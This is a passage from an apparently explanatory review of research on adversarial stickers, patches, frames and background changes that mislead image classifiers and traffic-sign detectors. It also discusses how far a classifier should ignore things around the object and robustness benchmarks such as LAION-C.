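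Assuming independence also exaggerates the effect of memory, because successive images of a sign look much alike and a pattern that works on one will often work on the next. If the outcome were the same at every chance, rates of 90% and 10% would not change, however many chances there were. Real cases lie between this and independence. The car that missed the stop sign in all three runs with each of two patterns did have a memory, so those patterns must have worked throughout the approach.

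To estimate how memory affects the published methods, Wang and colleagues measured how well each method's pattern hid a printed stop sign from the detector it was designed for, at distances from 0 to 30 metres. They then applied a version of the formula above and averaged the results over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and memorising times of up to one second.

| Method | Average success in single images | Success in the weakest five-metre stretch | Estimated success against a car with memory |
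|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

A car with memory would keep a detection for the rest of its approach, so an attack meant to hide a sign fails if it is weak over any one stretch. The FTE attack hid the sign in 89% of images at less than 5 metres and in 75% at 25–30 metres, but in only 3% at 15–20 metres, so the detector almost always saw the sign in that range.

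When patterns had to transfer to six other public detectors, their average success rate was 39.1% in single images and an estimated 12.6% with memory. These figures are a fairer comparison than 51.6% and 6.67%, because both come from the same printed patterns and the same detectors. Memory could account for much of the gap between academic results and the cars. It cannot be the only reason, because the one car without such a memory also resisted all six combinations tested on it. Its detector must have withstood the patterns in some other way.

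Wang and colleagues did not test the error that matters most for the 30 sign, in which the car detects the sign but misreads the number. For that error, the effect of memory depends on a design choice that outsiders don't know. If the car keeps its first reading, a sticker has to work from far away, where the sign is small and blurred, but if later readings replace earlier ones, it has to work close up, where the digits are clearest. The video results for the 30 sign, in which accuracy fell to 0.7%, suggest that a sticker over the 3 could work in either case, but none of these studies tested one on a commercial car.

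### False signs on real dashboards

The formula suggests that false signs should be the easier attack, and later results support this. Ma and colleagues generated pictures that detectors take for traffic signs but most people do not. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the pictures showed a real sign, compared with 90% for an actual sign. They then drove two commercial cars past printed versions, ten times in each arrangement. The pictures were meant to make one car detect a 5 km/h limit and the other a children crossing sign. The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of the runs.

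Memory may have contributed little to that result. In separate outdoor tests, the false speed limit fooled a detector in 97–99% of images by day and night, which left little room for memory to raise the rate. Memory could matter more for the false stop sign, which worked in 85% of images in sunshine but only 48% at night. At a 48% rate, a detector with five independent chances would detect the sign at least once 96% of the time. The 97% also doesn't measure how often a sticker on a real sign would mislead the same cars, because these are free-standing pictures, which an attacker could put on a billboard or the back of a van.

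In the tests on commercial cars, success meant a missing or false symbol on a display. The researchers did not measure whether a car braked or changed speed. Ma and colleagues studied braking only in a driving simulator, where their false stop sign stopped the car in all ten runs. Three false signs made with earlier methods never stopped it, because the simulated car recognised them only when it was too close to react in time. One brief detection, even a late one, may still be enough to put a false sign on the dashboard.

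## How much do things beside the object sway the prediction?

The false signs that appeared on real dashboards did not have to hide a genuine sign. Other additions can also cause errors without covering any of the object.

### Corner patches and borders

Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, tested how small such an element can be. They replaced a 42×42 square in each 299×299-pixel image, about 2% of the area, usually in a corner where it was unlikely to touch the main object. They then searched for content for the square that would raise Inception-v3's logit for a chosen wrong class and lower the logit of whichever class scored highest.

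A square designed for a single picture and position made the chosen class the top answer in 91% of cases and removed the original answer in 98%. These rates are hard to apply to real images, because the square's values could fall outside the range that pixels can take. Moving the square by one pixel also brought the original answer back.

Karmon and colleagues then made 14 patches with valid pixel values, each designed to cause a different wrong classification. They switched to a new picture and position at every step of the search, which gave them patches that worked on many images. In the bottom right corner of 100 new pictures, the patches produced the chosen class in 74.1% of cases and some wrong answer in 78.9%. Confidence reached 90% in only 28.3% of cases. The baseball patch worked on nearly every type of picture, while the volcano patch usually failed. Karmon and colleagues suggest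 that recognizing a volcano depends more on its overall structure, which is harder to imitate in a small square.

Żołna, Zając and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification*, added a thin frame around the picture, which left even the background intact. They used the same frame for every image and compared it with plain black and random-noise frames. ResNet-50 scored 76.1% on ImageNet without a frame.

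| Width of the frame | Black | Random noise | Designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 73.0% | 70.1% | 10.5% |
| 2 pixels | 72.9% | 67.6% | 0.4% |
| 4 pixels | 72.3% | 67.3% | 0.1% |

The one-pixel frame makes up less than 2% of the enlarged image. A black frame lowers accuracy by about 3 points and a designed one by about 66, so nearly all of the harm comes from the frame's content. A designed frame may do so much harm partly because it affects many places at once. In a 7×7 feature grid, 24 of the 49 cells lie along the edge, so a frame could add evidence for a wrong class to about half of the cells that the network averages.

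Very thin frames depend on exact pixel values. When Żołna and colleagues shrank the framed picture back to its original size, accuracy with the one-pixel frame recovered to 56.1%, but with the four-pixel frame it was only 1.2%. *Sparse-RS* (2020) also made frames for individual images, using 3–5% of the pixels and no access to the classifier's internals.

Alrasheedi and Zhong (2023), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Deep Neural Networks from Image Boundary*, changed existing pixels along the image border too slightly for people to notice. The changes covered less than 32% of the image and fooled six CNNs and a vision transformer in 95.2% of cases on average. On a 224×224 picture, 32% is a border about 20 pixels wide, which can include parts of the object, so this is weaker evidence about the surround than results from an added frame.

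Heat maps do not always show that a patch caused the error. For Żołna and colleagues' frames, the maps concentrated on the border. But when Karmon and colleagues computed which pixels would have to change to restore the right answer, many were outside the patch, and in some images almost none were inside it. They took this as evidence against the suggestion in *Adversarial Patch* that such patches work by being far more salient than real objects.

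### How an added object affects distant ones

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) tested detectors, which mark each object with a box, using ordinary objects instead of designed patterns. They cut an object out of one photograph and pasted it into another at many positions. In one living room, the detector sometimes missed a pasted elephant or labelled it a chair. At some of the elephant's positions, the detector also stopped detecting a cup or a book, or relabelled a chair as a couch. This happened even to some objects that the elephant did not overlap.

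One explanation is that a detector's features for an object also draw on the pixels around it. Rosenfeld and colleagues demonstrated this with a partly visible cat that the detector YOLOv3 labelled a zebra. The label stayed wrong when they blacked out everything outside the cat's box, but became correct when they also blacked out the non-cat pixels inside it. When they then filled the area outside the box with random values, the label changed to "dog".

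Non-maximum suppression, a step used in detectors, may also explain these results. A detector proposes many overlapping boxes, keeps the most confident one and discards those that overlap it heavily. If the elephant covers part of object A and A's box disappears, a box for object B that A's box had suppressed can reappear, and it may in turn suppress one further away. A classifier that gives one label per picture has no such step, so these results may overstate how far an added object's influence reaches in it.

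### Replacing the background

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues replaced the background behind each object. Their test collection, ImageNet-9, groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, vehicle and fish. In the Mixed-Same version, each object appears on a background from another picture of its own class, while in Mixed-Rand the background comes from a randomly chosen class. Both versions have the same artificial edges around the object, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of the background's class.

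ResNet-50, trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, scored 96.2% on the original pictures, 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand. The difference between the last two scores, called the "background gap", is 6.0 points. The 13.9-point drop from the originals to Mixed-Same includes damage from cutting and pasting, so it would be misleading to count the full 19.9-point drop from the originals to Mixed-Rand as reliance on the background. The gap was 6–14 points across five networks trained on ImageNet and 13–22 points for networks trained only on the nine broad classes. Xiao and colleagues found that neither ImageNet's finer classes nor its larger size explained much of this difference.

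The background alone is often enough to identify the class. Networks trained on pictures with the object removed classified 40–50% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Xiao and colleagues also estimate that a network trained on ordinary pictures could classify 35% of them correctly only with the help of the background. They used Mixed-Rand to measure its accuracy without a helpful background, so the estimate includes some errors caused by pasting objects onto other backgrounds.

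The worst backgrounds were much more harmful than random ones. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background in the collection made the network predict the background's class. One background taken from an insect picture made the network classify 52% of the other objects as "insect".

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, avoided pasting by adding random noise either to the object or to its background. They used ten classes of animals and vehicles and seven strengths of noise, and summarised the results as relative foreground sensitivity:

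RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā))

Here a_bg is accuracy with noise on the background, a_fg is accuracy with noise on the object, and ā is their average. The denominator is the largest gap possible for that average. If a model scores 90% with a noisy background and 70% with a noisy object, its RFS is 0.5. With scores of 60% and 40%, the gap is still 20 points, but the RFS is only 0.2 because a larger gap was possible. A negative RFS means that noise on the background lowers accuracy more than noise on the object.

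On average, models were more sensitive to noise on the object than on the background, but ships were often an exception. Heat maps suggested that the networks were using water and coastlines to identify them. As the noise grew stronger, transformers became relatively less sensitive to the background, while ResNets changed little. Moayeri and colleagues also found that CNNs trained to resist small pixel changes designed to cause errors relied more on the background than ordinary CNNs did, although all the models scored above 90% on clean pictures.

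### Newer classifiers

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), the broadest recent survey using swapped backgrounds, gives each of 326 models an "object focus" score based on how much accuracy it loses when the background comes from another class. ResNet-50 scores 0.93, which matches the ratio of accuracies in Xiao and colleagues' results (76.3% / 82.3%). CLIP-L/14 scores 0.94 and EVA02-B/14, a newer transformer, scores 0.97. If the score is this ratio, EVA02 loses 3% of its accuracy and ResNet-50 loses 7%. Object focus generally rises with accuracy on ordinary images, as Xiao and colleagues had seen in a smaller set of models.

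Training without labels does not always bring the same improvement. Hesse and colleagues trained only a final layer on features that a network had learned without labels. Object focus averaged 0.88 for these models, compared with 0.93 for ordinary supervised models. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) also reports a larger background gap for models such as DINOv2 than for standard networks trained on ImageNet.

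*LeVLJEPA* (2026) repeated the ImageNet-9 test to compare LeVLJEPA, a new method for training transformers on paired images and text, with InfoNCE and SigLIP. The classifiers on top of these transformers learned only the nine broad classes, so the fairer comparison is with the older ResNet-50 trained on those classes.

| Model | Original | Same-class background | Random-class background | Background gap (points) |
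|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on 1,000 classes | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| ResNet-50, trained on nine classes | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |
| InfoNCE transformer | 96.0% | 89.4% | 77.3% | 12.1 |
| SigLIP transformer | 96.4% | 89.4% | 78.4% | 11.1 |

The InfoNCE and SigLIP transformers have a slightly smaller gap than the nine-class ResNet-50, but still lose more than 11 points when the background comes from a random class. The LeVLJEPA transformer is more accurate than both in all three settings. It loses 5.95 points when the object is moved to a same-class background, compared with 6.57 for InfoNCE and 7.03 for SigLIP.

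Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, looked at how harm to the prediction increases as the object and background become less related. They erased the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the holes with plausible scenery, and pasted in objects from 918 classes. They measured how related two classes are by comparing the last-layer weights for each class in ten classifiers, treating classes as more closely related when their weights point in similar directions.

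All 35 models tested, including a CLIP transformer, became less accurate as this distance grew. Accuracy dropped by 9–19 points from the closest to the most distant pairs, averaging 14.5. After the researchers accounted for the objects' size and position and for the difficulty of individual objects and backgrounds, a drop of 9.9 points remained. However, some backgrounds, more often human environments than natural ones, gave higher accuracy with more distant objects.

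Since the distance measure comes from classifiers, the result could be partly circular. Bersch and colleagues therefore repeated the test with distances based on separately trained networks and again found a decline. Distances based on the meanings of class names gave different curves. The result thus applies to classes that are close by a classifier-based measure, which may differ from those that people consider related.

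With the object erased from the picture, six representative models still predicted its exact class 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. Keeping the object but replacing the background with black, white or noise lowered accuracy by 12–16 percentage points. The object therefore provides most of the evidence, but the background adds a substantial amount.

Some errors happen even though the network has found the object. In a subset of the mistakes by the transformer ViT-B/16, many individual tiles pointed to the right class. That class was among the model's top five answers in 98.7% of these cases. Tiles outside the object can also carry evidence from it. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) found that transformer-based models predicted the object's class in background regions about 90% of the time, but the evidence for that class in those regions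 fell once the object was removed.

Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, tested whether different classifiers struggle with the same backgrounds. Li pasted eight kinds of animals and vehicles onto eight kinds of background and used 20 classifiers to find the hardest pairing of objects with backgrounds. On new photographs, 14 other classifiers averaged 50.3% accuracy with random pairings and 43.7% with the hardest one. Classifiers that did better on ImageNet generally lost less accuracy. Measured against the average over all combinations, the five classifiers trained on additional data lost 4.6 points, while the 15 trained only on standard ImageNet lost 7.2.

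How much a background lowers accuracy depends heavily on the object. When the same objects were moved from plain grey to other backgrounds, accuracy on aeroplanes fell by 51 points on buildings but only 4 on clouds, while accuracy on dogs fell by at most 2 points on any background. An average over many classes can therefore hide a serious weakness in one of them.

In the newer results, stronger models are more accurate on mismatched backgrounds, but CNNs, transformers and image-text models all still rely on the background. That reliance may not all be a fault. None of these 2025 and 2026 studies repeated the corner-patch or frame tests, so they don't show whether newer classifiers are any better at resisting small designed additions beside the object.

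### The same element on the object and beside it

Rosenfeld and colleagues moved each pasted object across the whole scene, which allows a rough comparison. For 29 images, they counted how often the pasted object changed the detection of the original objects. They scored how well the old and new boxes matched, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The table shows how often the score fell below a loose threshold of 0.5 and a very strict one of 0.99.

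| Positions counted | Score below 0.5 | Score below 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| All positions | 20.6% | 75.6% |
| At most 20% of any object's box covered | 6.7% | 51.3% |
| No original object's box covered | 4.5% | 22.4% |

With the loose threshold, harm was more than four times as common over all positions as when the pasted object covered nothing. The true difference between "on" and "beside" is larger, because the first row includes both kinds of position. For example, if half of the positions involved no overlap, the rate for the other half would be about 37%, eight times the rate without overlap. Moayeri and colleagues' noise test showed a similar pattern for classifiers, except for ships.

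Position matters less when the harm comes mainly from the element's content. The rugby ball that changed EmoNet's prediction was almost as effective beside the person's head as on it. When Żołna and colleagues put a one-pixel frame around a slightly shrunken picture, ResNet-50 scored 33.9%. It scored 43.8% when the same frame covered the outermost pixels of the full-size picture, so hiding those pixels did not add to the harm. The frame may have worked better around the shrunken picture because the researchers had designed it for that placement.

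## How far from the object should a classifier's indifference extend?

Losing accuracy when the background changes is a flaw in a classifier only if it should have ignored the background. At least four rules about what to ignore are defensible, and they lead to different results even for simple pictures.

Under the object-only rule, a classifier ignores everything outside the object. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, give the example of a cheetah photographed after a snowfall in South Africa, which a classifier relying on the snow could mistake for a snow leopard. To apply the rule, they used a detector to find the object, cropped the picture around it and gave the crop to ConvNeXt. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 30.0%. On ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual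 settings and from unusual angles, it rose from 25.7% to 39.3%. But cropping to the middle of each ObjectNet picture, without a detector, gave 37.5%, so much of that gain may come from enlarging the object.

Under the context rule, a classifier treats the surroundings as evidence. When new pictures resemble the training pictures, ignoring the surroundings can never raise the best achievable accuracy, for the same reason that hiding part of the object can't. *Context in object detection* (2025), a literature review, describes how people also use the rest of a scene to infer what a partly hidden object is. A background can be informative even when it doesn't identify the exact class. Bersch and colleagues found that when classifiers saw only a background, about a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the right one, almost nine times the rate expected by chance.

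Janouskova and colleagues combined these two rules. They classified both the crop and the whole picture, weighted each answer's confidence by how clearly the detector had found an object, and kept the answer with the higher weighted confidence. For the fungi and the dogs in the table, they used a separate classifier trained on crops.

| Test pictures | Whole picture | Crop | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
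| ImageNet | 82.4% | 82.2% | 83.4% |
| Hard ImageNet, where the background is a strong clue | 81.3% | 76.4% | 81.3% |
| Fungi species | 47.6% | 45.0% | 48.2% |
| ImageNet-A | 10.4% | 30.0% | 25.6% |
| Dog breeds whose backgrounds change after training | 37.9% | 94.3% | 83.0% |

Cropping lowers accuracy on fungi, probably because many species grow only in certain environments, although the detector was also less precise on fungi. The combination does well on most of the sets, but it is less accurate than cropping when the background is misleading, because it relies on confidence and a misleading background can produce a confident wrong answer.

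Under the same-label rule, a classifier should ignore a change anywhere in the picture if and only if a competent viewer would say the correct label stays the same. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call these changes "nuisance" and changes that alter the label "semantic". This rule comes closest to what people want from a classifier, but it is hard to turn into a test.

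The fixed-patch rule requires a classifier to withstand every patch up to a given size, anywhere in the image. This worst-case standard suits security work, and applying it doesn't require anyone to judge individual images. Some defences provably meet it.

### Six test cases

The table applies the four rules to six additions, assuming that the fixed patch is large enough to contain each of them.

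| Addition | Object-only rule | Context rule | Same-label rule | Fixed-patch rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji on a blank part of a stop sign | Does not apply | Does not apply | Keep "stop" | Keep "stop" |
| Emoji on the wall behind the sign | Keep "stop" | Keep "stop", unless emoji usually go with another class | Keep "stop" | Keep "stop" |
| Tape that makes the 3 on a 30 sign look like an 8 | Does not apply | Check which limit suits the road | Change to "80" | Keep "30" |
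| Plate below a 30 sign limiting it to certain hours | Ignore the plate | Use the plate | Depends on whether the label is the type of sign or the limit in force | Ignore the plate |
| Second sign alongside | Ignore it, if it is clear which sign is the object | Use it | Depends on which sign the question is about | Ignore it |
| Dog pasted next to a cat | Depends on which animal is the object | Use each animal as evidence about the other | "Cat" is still true, but so is "dog" | Keep "cat" |

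A classifier may need to ignore something inside the object's edge and use something outside it. The first emoji is inside the edge but doesn't change the sign's meaning. The plate is outside, but a driver who ignores it may slow down at noon for a limit that applies only at night. The classifier can ignore the plate if it only has to name the type of sign, because "30" is still correct, but it must take the plate into account to report the limit in force.

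The right answer for the taped sign also depends on the task. If the tape matches the black of the digits, the picture shows an 80, so "80" is the correct label, though the legal limit on that road is presumably still 30. A classifier that keeps answering "30" has misread the picture, even if the mistake is the safe one. A car would need another source, such as a map, to find the real limit.

A second sign may be genuine, such as a different limit for an exit lane, or fake. In *Rogue Signs*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) drove past altered logos and home-made signs. Their recognition system took the logos for a chosen traffic sign in 57% of the detected frames, and the home-made signs in 95%. Under the context rule, such a fake could also affect how a classifier labels the genuine sign next to it.

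### Why no distance in pixels settles the matter

Neither the number of changed pixels nor their distance from the digits can replace the competent reader. Suppose two strips of tape, each 3×5 pixels, close the gaps on the left of the 3. They change 30 pixels, while a round emoji 16 pixels across changes about 200. Any limit on changed pixels that allows the emoji also allows the tape, though only the tape changes the label. Distance fails because the plate is farther from the digits than an emoji on the rim.

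Measuring how strongly the pixels change has the same problem. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple. They also added random noise to the original photograph, making both changes the same size as measured by the square root of the summed squared pixel differences, a standard measure. People can barely notice the noise, but replacing the goldfinch changes the correct label. The same problem arises in any collection with small objects, because covering a small object requires only a small change.

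Tramèr and colleagues also prove that finding an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. They call a distance aligned if every picture is closer to all pictures with the same label than to any picture with a different one. Anyone who had such a distance could classify every picture correctly by storing one labelled example per class and giving each new picture the label of the nearest example.

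### Keeping the answer when the label has changed

A classifier is excessively invariant if it keeps the same answer when the correct label has changed, for example by still labeling the taped sign "30". Most robustness tests cannot detect this error because they use only changes that leave the correct label the same.

Jacobsen and colleagues tested a classifier's indifference using a network that can run backwards, from output to image. Its last layer has as many numbers as the image has pixel values. For ImageNet, 1,000 of these are the logits, and the network doesn't use the rest to classify the image. They combined the logits from one picture with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second one, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 class probabilities as the first. The network was about as accurate as ResNet-18,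 and a search found pictures with the same effect for an ordinary ResNet-152.

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, found a continuous path between such pictures. They started from a photograph of a goose and moved step by step towards one of a Scottish terrier. At each step, they removed the part of the change that would have affected the "goose" score most directly:

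Δ⊥ = Δ − g × (g · Δ) / ‖g‖²

Here Δ is the remaining difference from the terrier picture, and g is the gradient of the classification error. A small correction then kept ResNet-50's confidence in "goose" high. The model was still very confident in that label at the end of the path, even though people would clearly see a terrier there.

These pictures are weaker evidence about tape than they may seem, because the final picture can also be described as an ordinary adversarial example: a terrier photograph with a barely visible change that makes the network answer "goose". Jacobsen and colleagues acknowledge that if the change can be any size, both descriptions can fit the same picture and differ only in their starting point.

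The digit experiments by Tramèr and colleagues are closer to the tape case. They used MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, and in one example turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand, changing each pixel by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Forty people then labelled the edited digits. For 88% of the edits, at least 70% of the people who judged the digit agreed on a new label.

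Tramèr and colleagues tested the same edits on a classifier whose certified accuracy on MNIST was 87% for changes within this limit. On the hand-edited digits, its labels matched people's only 12% of the time. The proof behind the 87% figure was valid, but it guaranteed that the classifier's label would stay the same even when an edit had changed the correct one.

An undefended network did better than networks designed for robustness on edits that changed people's answers. When the edits were limited by the number of changed pixels, which of these tests is the most like adding a sticker, the undefended network agreed with people 80% of the time, compared with 27–58% for five robust networks.

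### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

The argument for a trade-off starts from the smallest change that gives a picture a different label. Tramèr and colleagues call its size ε*(x):

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) is a different, clear label }

Here O gives the label a competent reader would choose. In the tape example, ε* is at most 30 pixels, but the emoji changes 200, so no single limit handles both. A classifier that withstands every change of up to 20 pixels may still fail with the emoji. One that withstands every change of up to 200 pixels must keep its original label when someone adds the tape, even though the tape makes that label wrong.

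This argument assumes that the measure of size doesn't match people's judgement and that the same limit applies to every kind of change. It doesn't rule out a classifier that handles both cases, since a person can ignore the emoji and notice the tape.

The experiments also showed that training MNIST classifiers to resist even fairly small changes made them more excessively invariant than an undefended network. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that such classifiers still do well on ordinary tests because the data contain misleading regularities. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8 but has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Adding small rotations and shifts during training reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same trade-off in natural photographs once classifiers can withstand larger changes, but did not demonstrate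 it there.

Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, attribute the conflict between accuracy and robustness to a fixed limit on the size of changes a classifier should ignore. They prove that for some data, a limit only slightly too large makes the most accurate classifier and the most robust one disagree on half of all cases. They propose a limit that depends on the picture, such as half the distance to the nearest training example with a different label.

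That proposal wouldn't fully solve the sign problem. If the nearest 80 sign in the training set differs from the 30 sign in 300 pixels, the limit would be 150 pixels, five times the size of the tape. A limit below 30 pixels would let the classifier respond to the tape, but wouldn't protect against the emoji.

In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) make a similar objection about the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. They argue that requiring the same output everywhere near a picture is an overcorrection, and propose "local equivariance" instead, meaning that the output should change as the true label probabilities change. This avoids the contradiction in principle, but applying it still requires estimating those changes.

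Training on both kinds of change helps somewhat. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of training a CNN on MNIST. The table gives their accuracy.

| Training | Unaltered digits | Changes that keep the label | Changes that alter the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
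| With label-keeping changes | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| With both kinds of change | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both kinds gives the best overall result if between 43% and 90% of the altered digits have a new label. Outside that range, one of the other two networks does better. The results come from one small network and 100 test examples of each kind of change, so the exact range is uncertain.

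A similar problem occurs outside image classification. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (2026) reports that training networks to ignore irrelevant changes to a graph also made them respond less to some changes that should have altered the answer.

### Who judges whether the label has changed?

The formula for an altered image, x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p, makes it possible to write the same-label rule as a condition on masks and contents. If O(x) is again a competent reader's label for x, the changes that a classifier should ignore are

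A(x) = { (m, p) : O(x′) = O(x) }

The classifier f meets the rule on x if f(x′) = O(x) for every pair in A(x). If O(x′) differs from O(x), f should return O(x′).

Whether a change is allowed depends on the mask, the content and the picture together, so fixed lists of permitted masks and contents are not enough. If a sign shows a black 3 on a white background, filling the gaps in the 3 with white changes nothing, but filling them with black makes it an 8. The same black strips make no difference to a sign that already shows an 8.

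The condition describes a perfect classifier, one that gives the right answer for every altered picture with a clear label. But because O stands for a person, the condition provides no automatic way to test for such a classifier.

Researchers usually ask a panel, and the result can depend on how they count the answers. Suppose eight out of ten people read a roughly taped sign as 80 and two read it as 30. Tramèr and colleagues required 70% agreement, so they would count the label as changed to 80. Rauter and colleagues used the most common answer, which would also be 80. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) requires unanimity, so it would exclude the picture. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for human evaluation, uses the whole distribution of answers, here 80% for "80" and 20% for "30".

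Labeling altered images without human judgment can make a classifier much less accurate. When Rauter and colleagues retrained an ordinary network on 500 altered digits labeled by an algorithm, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 7.9%. With labels from ten people, it was 95.0%. But a panel is useful only if its members know the subject, and most people cannot identify a species of fungus even in an unaltered image.

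### Abstaining and giving several labels

Allowing a classifier to abstain avoids some of these disputes. Brown and colleagues proposed a contest in which a classifier labels each picture "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. Attackers may submit any picture, made in any way. They win if all the human judges agree on one label and the classifier confidently gives the other. To prevent a classifier from abstaining on everything, the contest requires it to answer at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures, and to answer those correctly.

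Abstaining works well when an occluder has hidden the evidence. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for abstaining, a classifier should answer only when its top probability is above 1 − c. If the first digit is hidden and 20, 30 and 80 are equally likely, the top probability is one third, so the classifier should abstain whenever c is less than two thirds.

This calculation fails if the probabilities are wrong, as they were when the toaster patch produced 99% confidence. A classifier could do well in the contest by abstaining on every picture with a sticker, but a car still needs to recognize a stop sign with an emoji on it.

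When a dog is pasted into a picture of a cat, allowing several labels is a better solution. Janouskova and colleagues point out that ImageNet pictures often contain several objects, and the labelled one isn't always the most prominent. Softmax probabilities sum to 1, so adding a dog lowers the probability of "cat" even if the "cat" logit is unchanged. Suppose "cat" has a logit of 5 and "dog" a logit of 0, with no other classes. The probability of "cat" is 99.3%, but it falls to 50% if the pasted dog raises the "dog" logit to 5.

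A multi-label classifier can instead treat each class as a separate yes-or-no question, with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) for a logit z. "Cat" then stays at 99.3% and "dog" rises from 50% to 99.3%. The same method could report two neighbouring signs, but matching each limit to its lane would also require the signs' positions. It doesn't help with the tape, because one sign can't set a limit of both 30 and 80. An emoji could still raise the logit of a sign that isn't there.

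### Where does an object mask end?

The object-only rule needs a mask that marks where the object ends, and small errors in this mask can matter. On the round sign with a radius of 28 pixels, a mask that is two pixels too small all round cuts 14% of the sign's area from its rim. A mask that is two pixels too large adds surroundings equal to 15% of that area. An emoji that touches the rim could also end up inside the mask.

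Even a perfect mask can reveal the class. If a stop sign is painted grey right up to its edge, the grey octagon that remains is enough to identify it among the German signs. Xiao and colleagues made several kinds of background-only pictures. In one, they blacked out the object along its outline, which leaves a silhouette. In another, they blacked out the whole box around it, which hides the outline but still shows roughly how large and wide the object was. In a third, they filled the box with copies of the background, which hides more of the shape but also replaces some genuine background.

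Bersch and colleagues used generated backgrounds, which leave no silhouette, but the objects pasted into them have artificial edges. Their finding about unrelated backgrounds held in 30,000 additional images after they accounted for these abrupt edges.

Cropping to a rectangle doesn't require the object's exact outline, but the detector still has to find the right object. On Hard ImageNet, combining crops with whole pictures lowered the accuracy of SigLIP2, an image-text model, by 1.3 points. When Janouskova and colleagues gave the detector the correct label to search for, the combination improved accuracy. That label isn't available in actual use, because it is what the classifier has to predict.

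## Do models trained on web-scale data still fail?

Most of the classifiers described so far learned from ImageNet or from smaller collections. Newer models learn from hundreds of millions or billions of web pictures, often with their captions. Some of those pictures are blurred or badly compressed, and others carry watermarks, stickers or emoji. A good score on an older robustness test may therefore mean only that the model saw similar damage during training.

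Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) built the *LAION-C* benchmark to avoid this problem. They searched LAION, a huge public collection of captioned web pictures, and easily found examples of the noise, blur and bad weather that Hendrycks and Dietterich used in their tests. They then designed six distortions that should be rare online, though not absent, since photo mosaics and glitch art do exist on the web. As a check, they measured each benchmark's distance from LAION in a CLIP model's features. The distance was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for the older benchmark.

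The test pictures are ImageNet photographs in 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, with 273 photographs per class. Each photograph appears under each of the six distortions at five strengths, making about 131,000 images. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024. Nineteen students also labelled 600 images each, or 11,400 trials in all. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Their practice images had different distortions, so they could not learn the test distortions in advance.

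The table gives average accuracy over the five strengths. Random guessing would score about 6%. EVA-G is the best model overall. ViT-H is a large transformer that was pretrained on two billion captioned web images, then trained further on ImageNet, while this ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet.

| Distortion | EVA-G | ViT-H | ResNet-50 | Average person | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
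| Mosaic: other pictures of similar colour replace each tile | 48.8% | 45.2% | 28.0% | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| Vertical Lines: short, bent lines redraw the picture | 53.6% | 51.2% | 18.8% | 43.6% | 55.3% |
| Glitched: strips and colours shift sideways | 70.8% | 69.8% | 20.8% | 71.0% | 78.7% |
| Luminance Checkerboard: squares become lighter or darker | 97.2% | 88.2% | 23.4% | 53.1% | 63.4% |
| Geometric Shapes: 150 to 1,000 shapes cover the picture | 81.0% | 64.4% | 21.2% | 34.3% | 40.4% |
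| Stickers: 100 to 1,200 pieces of other photographs cover it | 53.4% | 24.6% | 7.0% | 29.1% | 35.7% |
| All six | 67.5% | 57.3% | 19.9% | 47.0% | 55.2% |

Both larger models do far better than ResNet-50, so the progress extends to kinds of damage that are uncommon online. But Stickers remains hard, and ResNet-50 does barely better than guessing on it.

### Stickers and the background between them

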